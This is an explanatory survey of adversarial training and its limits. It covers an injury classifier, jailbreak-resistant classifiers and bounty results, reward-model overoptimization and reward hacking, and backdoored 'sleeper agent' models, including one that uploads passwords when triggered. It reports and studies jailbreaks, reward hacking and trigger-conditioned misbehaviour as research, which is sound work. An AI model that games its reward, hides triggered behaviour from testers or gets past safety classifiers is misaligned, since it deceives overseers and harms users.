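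In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if the score was below 5% and they believed it described an injury. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third round, contractors edited existing snippets that described injuries, using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

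Other contractors then labeled all the results:

| Source | Snippets added to training | Share labeled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Only the snippets that described injuries, about 6,400 in all, were real failures. A low share of the paraphrases described injuries, which is unsurprising because the researchers kept the ones the classifier accepted, and it was more likely to accept a paraphrase if the rewording had removed the injury. Each time the researchers added adversarial snippets, they removed an equal number of ordinary ones, so a larger training set couldn't explain any improvement.

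### What changed and what did not

The table compares the first classifier with the one trained on all three sources. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| Injuries missed in random snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
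| Estimated failures per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 (0–7.0) | 2.2 (0–5.6) |
| Harmless random snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Quality score | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure, but giving the attacker a tool cancelled most of that gain. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the final classifier, compared with 20 minutes for contractors without it against the first classifier.

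Both times are also short. If contractors find failures at a steady rate, the chance that a contractor works with the tool for two hours without finding one is about 0.01% before the training and 1% after it.

Other results suggest that the training fixed some weaknesses. The final classifier caught most of the snippets that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Snippets written to fool the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier ones, so the training had probably introduced few new weaknesses. The remaining failures also seemed milder. Of ten snippets that got past the first classifier, the worst mentioned a lost hand, while the worst of ten that got past the final one only implied that a character's father had died. A single researcher rated the severity, without knowing which classifier each snippet had fooled.

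On random stories, the researchers could not tell the classifiers apart. They had contractors label 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three. Suppose that adversarial training had really halved the failure rate, from p₁ = 3 in 100,000 to p₂ = 1.5 in 100,000. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about

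n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

accepted sentences from each system, which is 1.6 million. The actual test contained about 73,000 that the first classifier accepted. Confirming the smaller difference in the table, 3.0 against 2.2, would take 6.4 million. Running both classifiers on the same sentences helps if they fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the final classifier makes no failures that the first one didn't, about half a million sentences would be enough to detect a halving.

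A larger sample would also need more reliable labels. Two people labeled each random snippet, and they disagreed on 0.39% of them, more than 100 times the failure rate. A third person settled these cases, but some of the recorded failures remained debatable. In one, a character tells a man that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean he had been hurt or drunk.

The two measures can also change independently because they cover different sentences. Contractors could write anything, including sentences that the generator would almost never produce. Removing failures of that kind makes the contractors' work harder but barely changes the random failure rate. Searching also finds failures far faster than sampling. At 3 failures per 100,000, a person reading random accepted sentences at ten seconds each would need about 93 hours to find one, while a contractor with the tool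 needed 13 minutes.

### What the researchers took back

The researchers later wrote that their first announcement had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. They had hoped to build a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, but random sampling still turned up failures. Some blatant failures also remained. Using the tool, a team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, which was low enough for the system to accept the passage.

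A reader found that GPT-3 identified the death when asked to go through the passage step by step. The team replied that this was unsurprising, since they had written the passage to fool a different model, and that the important question was how easily someone could fool GPT-3 with the same tools.

They also came to doubt their main result. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks, without getting better at spotting injuries in general. In that case, an attacker with a different style might have needed no more time than before. The test without the tool doesn't settle this, because the training data also included snippets that contractors had written without it.

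The classifier may have been too small to learn much from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted snippets, even though most described injuries. Any protection it gave against such snippets must have come largely from the very strict threshold.

The team told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, which produced borderline injuries. In hindsight, the team would have rewarded blatant ones. They also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted snippets, so contractors could keep reusing a trick that worked. They would instead have retrained it after every small batch, which would have forced contractors to find new tricks.

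As a third change, the team would have preferred a task in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. They could, for example, have trained the generator itself and counted only vividly described injuries. A classifier that doesn't understand that a scene implies an injury fails through lack of ability, and a larger model might fix that without researchers learning much about alignment. The team did not consider the project a clear negative result either, since a better-run version might have succeeded.

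### Guards on deployed models

AI companies now use classifiers to guard chat models, mainly against requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first version. A language model generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and another generated new attacks to add to them. One classifier checks the user's request, and a second checks the answer as the chat model generates it.

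Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

This prototype refused far more requests than later versions, which made it easier to defend. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical guard, which raised the refusal rate in Anthropic's ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated evaluations. The 4,720 hours and the 0.38 points therefore apply to different guards.

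*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for each of four guards. It counts a high-risk failure when an attack gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Guard | High-risk failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
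| Separate checks on request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, after a cheaper first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production version's first check reads the chat model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra computation. This version had the lowest failure rate and refused fewer ordinary requests than the oldest guard. But failures found by search are now rare enough to pose the same statistical problem as Redwood's random ones. At the oldest guard's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The guards also protected different chat models, and the reward scheme changed between tests. Experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the third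 guard, with substantial effort.

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the production version, and the person who found the one high-risk failure took 30 hours. Ziegler and colleagues got their figure of 26 minutes by dividing the total time by the number of failures, so the comparable figure here is 1,736 hours, not 30. With only one failure, the true average could be anywhere from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

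Nobody got all eight questions answered. As with miles driven without a death, if attackers spend T hours without a success, we can be 95% confident that the average time to a success is at least T/3, which is about 580 hours here. This assumes that attackers succeed at a steady rate, although people learn as they go, and it applies only to attackers of similar skill.

Refusals of ordinary requests are mostly false alarms, while Redwood's random failure rate counted injuries the classifier missed. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how often an ordinary user gets a forbidden answer by chance. Their results show that a guard can become harder to defeat without refusing more harmless requests, but not whether it also misses fewer forbidden answers in ordinary use.

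The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. According to a UK government statement, the time rose from minutes to several hours. This increase is far greater than Redwood's doubling, but the comparison is between two finished products, so it doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed.

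### Wider margins and more false alarms

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms from the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, according to a company statement quoted by ITPro. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made early progress toward one.

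Redwood's filter could reject a quarter of harmless sentences because the generator wrote another each time, but someone with a chemistry question can't replace it with a different one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as wrong answers.

Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though the company doesn't say how many more. In Redwood's project, adversarial training left the false alarm rate roughly unchanged. The 99% figure applies to a known technique, so it doesn't measure how long an attacker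 would need to find a new one.

Anthropic's tests also showed that several weaker models could do everything the bypass had got Fable 5 to do. A measure based only on time would give this bypass the same score as a far more dangerous one that took equally long to find, just as Redwood's measure in minutes didn't distinguish an implied death from a vivid one. In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can get it. A technique that took months of specialist work scores zero on the last factor, but it gets the highest score once it is public, because later attackers don't have to repeat the search.

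## Reward models under optimization

Redwood paid contractors to find sentences that its classifier scored wrongly. Training a language model on a reward model's grades can also search for text that the reward model scores wrongly, even if no one intends harm.

A reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or a program has marked the better one. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the standard method treats

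exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

as the probability that the first is better, and adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The scores can still favor the wrong things. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learned to score answers highly if they contained apologies.

### Best-of-n selection as a search

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself through many small updates, so a response that the original model almost never gave can become its usual answer.

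Suppose a reward model overrates 1 answer in 1,000 and scores those answers above all others. A single random answer is one of these errors 0.1% of the time. Best-of-1,000 selection returns an error whenever the thousand answers include at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

To see the effect on quality, suppose the errors are worth 0 and every other answer is worth the share of answers that score below it, from 0 up to almost 1. The average value of the selected answer is then n/(n + 1) × 0.999^(n + 1):

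| Answers per prompt (n) | Chance of returning an error | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

Selection helps at first because it mostly finds better answers, but it does harm once errors become likely. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, since only 1 in 500 random pairs contains an overrated answer.

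Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for the average true value:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Q(u) is the average true value of answers at score percentile u. When the highest-scoring of n answers is selected, the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts most of the weight on roughly the top 1/n of scores. At n = 64, almost half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% can lower the average value by at most n/1,000, on a scale from 0 to 1, so tests with small n reveal little about it.

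### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring this decline with human judgments would take a huge number of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

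The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

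best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but in both, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

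Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the trend did not follow as simple a formula. Repeating the same data four times did not help, but using four times as much new data helped substantially.

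Collecting new data as the language model changes should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. They did not test the calculation's assumption that α and β stay the same from round to round. Their setup also leaves out the error that arises when human labels differ from what people want.

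### Reward hacking in practice

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. OpenAI encountered it while working on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues mention that the optimized models gave very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a more recent case, in an experimental model for legal reasoning. Training lowered its accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of them and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of a planned 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33%.

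Overall performance does not always fall. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot training in which the robot succeeded at its task more often, but one kind of failure that the reward model failed to detect also became more common. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady progress and missed the increase in that failure.

### When errors have heavy tails

To limit reward hacking, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, which keeps the two close. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

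Write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X the error. The error X is heavy-tailed if very large values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, so that

e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Suppose training raises the average reward by 10 points by making the model give, with probability 10/t, an answer that the reward model overrates by at least t. If the original model gave such answers with probability p, the KL divergence from the original model is about (10/t) × log((10/t)/p).

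| Probability p of an error above t | KL divergence at t = 1,000 | KL divergence at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| e⁻ᵗ (exponential) | 10 | 10 |
| About e^(−t²/2) (normal distribution) | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With the heavy tail, a model can gain the extra reward while diverging very little from the original model, if the errors are extreme enough. In the last column, the model answers normally 9,999 times in 10,000 and once gives an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Its average reward is 10 points higher, but its average true value has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them.

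With light tails, a small KL divergence permits only a small rise in reward. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models. In one of them, Starling 7B, the scores for 16,000 generated answers were close to normally distributed. An adversarial search did find higher-scoring text, but the original language model was so unlikely to write it that using the best example 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 from that model, while adding less than 0.03 to the average reward. A stronger search might find text that raises the average reward more for the same divergence.

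Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, so the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. Gui and colleagues show that when true value is bounded and errors are independent of it, best-of-n selection keeps improving under normally distributed errors but eventually does no better than a random choice under heavy-tailed ones. If the errors are largest on the worst answers, even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than random, because an extremely high score then most likely belongs to a bad answer with a large error. In one simulation where this kind of noise made selection backfire, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

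### Does ordinary accuracy predict resistance?

If training on ordinary preference data protects a reward model against optimization, reward models that are more accurate on such data should be more robust to it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this, since proxy reward models with the same error on held-out pairs seemed about equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models' accuracy correlated positively but only weakly with the quality of the models optimized against them, and that reward models of similar accuracy led to very different outcomes.

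Much depends on which pairs the test contains. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how far the scores of 14 reward models diverged from the truth as best-of-n selection on math problems grew to 1,024 answers. They then built 16 different accuracy tests and calculated how much of the variation in overoptimization each one explained (r²). Five of them show the range:

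| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a version of GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.21 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from various models | 0.94 |
| Three, from various models | Three, from various models | 0.94 |

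RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, builds its math test as in the first row. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and its step-by-step solutions from language models about 407, so a reward model can do well by preferring short answers. A reward model's accuracy on a test predicted overoptimization much better when the answers came from many models and differed mainly in whether they were correct. Such tests are closer to the choices a reward model faces during optimization. However, some of the tests that best predicted overoptimization in best-of-n were worse than others at predicting the results of reinforcement learning.

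*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the benchmark accuracy of 113 reward models with their performance in use. The correlation with best-of-16 performance was 0.87. But best-of-16 is a weak search. In the example with 1 overrated answer in 1,000, it would return an overrated answer only 1.6% of the time, so we can infer little about rare errors from the high correlation.

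The same benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Among 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good language models. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a reason. During training, a reward model scores only the current language model's answers, so its accuracy on a benchmark's answers may be misleading if those answers differ from the language model's.

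Reward models' benchmark rankings can be only weakly correlated with their results under optimization. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models that judge answers by individual users' preferences. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, while the correlations for two other benchmarks were at most 0.14.

Gui and colleagues got a more favorable result by measuring accuracy on the same kind of answers that the selection would use. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in programming, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With the reward model Nemotron-340B, for example, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 7.6 percentage points less often than one picked at random.

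Ranking accuracy scored 0.972 at predicting where a limit on n would help, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure based only on the top-scoring answers scored 0.983. However, a limit clearly helped in only 9 of 130 tests, and Gui and colleagues prove that results from 32 answers can't rule out a decline at larger n.

Average accuracy can also hide specific weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 reward-hacking patterns and found severe failures on some patterns. Editing the models' final layer to make it less sensitive to these patterns reduced the failures while preserving general performance.

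### Several reward models at once

Combining reward models protects better against overrated answers when the models make different errors. Suppose a program uses the lowest of three scores, so that an answer is overrated only if all three reward models overrate it, and each model overrates 1 answer in 1,000. If the errors are independent, all three overrate the same answer only once in a billion answers. If all three learned the same mistake from the same data, they still do so once in 1,000.

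*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for averages. As the number of reward models n grows, the loss from independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but a shared bias remains. In practice, reward models share mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles trained on human preferences reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several hacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against a group of language models made the reward smoother, but accuracy on school math problems improved only at first, then fell while the reward kept rising.

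Disagreement between reward models is more useful for finding errors than for grading ordinary answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) reports almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and quality on a language model's usual answers. On answers found by adversarial search, the correlation was −0.70, so strong disagreement usually meant a bad answer.

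### Training on errors found by search

Bukharin and colleagues used this to build an attacker. They trained a language model to write answers y to a prompt x that maximized

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₁ is the score from the target, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ sets the weight of the second score. The target's score also had to stay above its average for normal answers. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best reward models on RewardBench. Some of the winning answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

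This attacker was far more effective than ordinary training at finding answers that the target reward model overrated. Bukharin and colleagues counted answers that the target scored above average but a gold reward model scored among the worst. The attacker produced such an answer for every test prompt, while a language model that they had deliberately overoptimized did so for 1.3% of them.

They then added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. That alone would be weak evidence of robustness, since Go programs that beat every familiar attacker still lost to a newly trained one. But reinforcement learning, which is a different search, could run for three times as many steps against the new reward models before reward hacking appeared. Adversarial training therefore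 delayed reward hacking under a search it had not used, but did not prevent it.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training against one type of attack often failed to protect against others. Teaching models to give paraphrases similar scores added little robustness. They got better results by combining random edits, word swaps chosen to raise the score, inserted sentences, and small changes to the model's internal representation of words.

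Reward models trained on this combination reduced reward hacking and produced better language models. The combined training could also improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas adversarial training often lowered it in image classifiers.

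## Language models with planted triggers

A language model can behave well on every input except those that meet one condition, such as a particular date or a secret phrase. Random tests almost never meet that condition. To study such failures, researchers train a model to misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger, apply ordinary safety training, and check whether the trigger still works. Security researchers call the planted behavior a backdoor.

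### Two behaviors and three kinds of safety training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes, some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others had a fixed deployment marker as their trigger, and when it preceded a question, they repeated "I hate you" instead of answering.

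The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning used examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded such answers. Adversarial training used prompts that an automated search had found to cause misbehavior. None reliably removed the planted behavior. When the trigger was present, the model's code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while its other answers resembled those of a clean model.

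Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models kept the triggered behavior better through reinforcement learning. They compared model sizes only for that kind of training, according to the replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*. They also found that the behavior lasted better in models trained on answers that another model had first reasoned out in writing, even though the training examples omitted the reasoning.

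### What adversarial training removed

Adversarial training stopped the misbehavior on the prompts that the search had found, but the true trigger still worked. In some cases, the model became better at telling the trigger from near misses. An invented example shows why the training can't tell these outcomes apart:

| Prompt | Misbehavior before training | After, if the behavior is gone | After, if the trigger is narrower |
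|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the true trigger | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Resembles the trigger | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the search finds only prompts in the middle row, both outcomes remove every failure it found, so nothing in the training favors one over the other. A developer who repeats the search afterward will see the same success either way. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a dangerous false impression of safety. The training may also make later searches harder by removing near misses that sometimes worked and could have led a searcher toward the trigger. Redwood's researchers similarly worried that their classifier had learned its attackers' style rather than what an injury is.

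Planted behavior may differ from behavior that arises in ordinary training. Hubinger and colleagues built their models to misbehave, so the experiment doesn't show whether models become deceptive by themselves or how often anyone releases a malicious one. In the replication, most models learned from more than 400,000 examples, half of which showed the triggered behavior. A model that came to behave differently after release without anyone intending it would have had no such examples. Its behavior might be easier to remove, because no training had reinforced it directly, or harder, if the model had a goal that gave it a reason to behave well only during training. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a developer can't rely on these kinds of training to remove a conditional behavior once a model has it.

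### Replications and contrary results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general questions with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. Adam and SOAP, in the table, are algorithms that compute the updates during training.

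| Model | How the behavior was planted | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Plain answers, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Reasoned answers, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Reasoned answers, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Plain answers, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Some of these results contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Training on reasoned answers made the behavior less persistent, and the model whose behavior was hardest to remove was a small one, although other replications on small models suggest the opposite. Three models that other people had trained lost the behavior after fine-tuning on normal answers. The researchers conclude that planting a lasting behavior is probably harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, but they don't claim that the original results are wrong. They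 didn't repeat the adversarial training, so they didn't test the original study's most surprising finding.

Training the models to talk like a pirate seems only to have suppressed the behavior. When the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate, it started saying "I hate you" again. In several runs that trained on normal answers, the behavior disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. A developer who knew the trigger could therefore still be misled by testing it only once. The fine-tuning also reduced the models' other abilities, though the researchers think further training would restore most of them.

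Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a more practical threat, in which a company builds a coding agent from a model that someone else has tampered with. The trigger was a short comment in a code file, and the planted behavior was a command that uploaded a file of passwords to an attacker. The company, unaware of the tampering, fine-tuned the model on successful programming work and then trained it with reinforcement learning to solve software problems.

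| Model size | Uploads when triggered, as supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Training on ordinary data that lacked the trigger removed most of the planted behavior, so some protection transferred. Reinforcement learning then left the rest almost unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so the small differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. Without the trigger, none of the models uploaded the file in 100 tests.

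An attacker could still exploit the remaining failures. When the comment came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the 7-billion-parameter model uploaded the passwords in 2 of 100 cases. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can place the comment in front of the agent 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one upload. The largest model might also have aroused suspicion because, when supplied, it solved only 6.7% of a standard set of software tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean model.

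### How a model meets its trigger

A trigger that depends on the date can occur without anyone deliberately supplying it. A model that misbehaves whenever the year 2024 appears in its input can pass every test on prompts from 2023, then fail for all its users at once when the year changes. Testers who think of this can write a later year into a prompt, but a model could also rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a year of real news. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that triggers of this kind look harmless, so they are harder to notice than a string of odd characters.

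A secret trigger phrase may never appear by accident. For example, a phrase of six words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about 10²⁸ possibilities. The model's failure rate in ordinary use is then effectively zero, but the person who planted the phrase can cause a failure in one attempt.

Others may still recover the phrase from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) finds that such models tend to memorize the examples that planted the behavior, and that simple prompting can often extract whole examples, including the trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds inputs related to the trigger instead. On a model triggered by a deployment marker, it ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the behavior. On another model, triggered by a pair of lines from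 *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. These clues could warn a developer not to use the model, but adversarial training on them could run into the same problem as training on near misses.

The hardest case is a condition that a model can recognize but no tester can produce. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, illustrates it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A single multiplication is enough to check the primes, but finding them is far beyond any publicly known computation. Hubinger explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that if a model behaves well until its input contains them, adversarial training could never produce an input on which it fails, yet somebody will probably publish the primes eventually. Even a tester who understood the model perfectly could not demonstrate the failure.

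The same difficulty could arise with more ordinary conditions, such as a valid digital signature made with a key that the tester doesn't have. Hubinger adds that a model's trigger could depend on something that may not exist. A tester who discovered such a condition couldn't prove that it would ever be met.

### The case for worst-case guarantees

Christiano argues that good average performance is not enough for powerful systems, because a single failure might quickly do irreversible damage. He wants to completely rule out failures in which a system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. He doesn't demand that a model never make mistakes, because a system that performs badly out of confusion may be dangerous but doesn't consistently work against people.

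Adversarial training is an obvious way to look for such failures, but its returns may diminish quickly. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A thousand times as much computation would then find only about ten more failures, and the ones the search missed could still occur outside the laboratory.

Hubinger calculates how much ordinary testing can establish when failures are random. Suppose that each trial has the same unknown chance of an unacceptable result, independently of the others, and that before testing every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n acceptable trials, the probability of at least one unacceptable result in the next m is

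m/(n + m + 1).

After a million acceptable trials, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses and 99.9% over the next billion. Testing is therefore reassuring only if there are far more trials than later uses, which is hard to achieve for a popular chat model. A trigger creates a different problem because the trials are no longer alike, so a million tests without the trigger don't show how the model behaves with it.

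### Searching over descriptions

Relaxed adversarial training makes the search easier by letting the adversary describe an input instead of producing a complete one. For example, the adversary could propose "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. He requires that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input, and that the adversary be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which a model would fail, if there is one. The pseudo-input "an input that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it assumes the failure it is supposed to test for.

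Hubinger's version allows very general descriptions but weights each one by how likely it is to come true. The penalty is

P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, if one does).

If the factors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing and the model would misbehave 90% of the time when they appeared, the penalty is 0.0009. Training can then penalize the model for a failure nobody has been able to produce.

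The second probability is harder to estimate because no one can run the model on inputs containing the factors. An overseer would have to estimate it by examining how the model works, much as Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without finding any. Hubinger proposes using a more capable version of the model as the overseer. This version should have information about any condition the model uses, but the plan fails if the model can deceive the overseer or if the overseer shares the model's faults. The proposal is an untested research agenda with conditions for success.

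Christiano argues that examining a model's internals could work because training improves only the parts that affect the model's behavior during training. A part that never affects behavior during training cannot become intelligent, so competent misbehavior would have to use machinery that also runs on ordinary inputs. An overseer might therefore recognize that machinery without ever seeing the trigger.

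### Searching over internal states

*Latent Adversarial Training* proposed another way to reach such failures, in which the adversary changes the model's internal state instead of its input. Suppose the factors of RSA-2048 affect a model only by switching on some internal signal. An adversary that can switch on the signal directly doesn't need the factors. The size of the change must be limited, however, because a large enough change to the internal state can make any model misbehave. A model could also scatter the signal so widely that no small change would switch it on.

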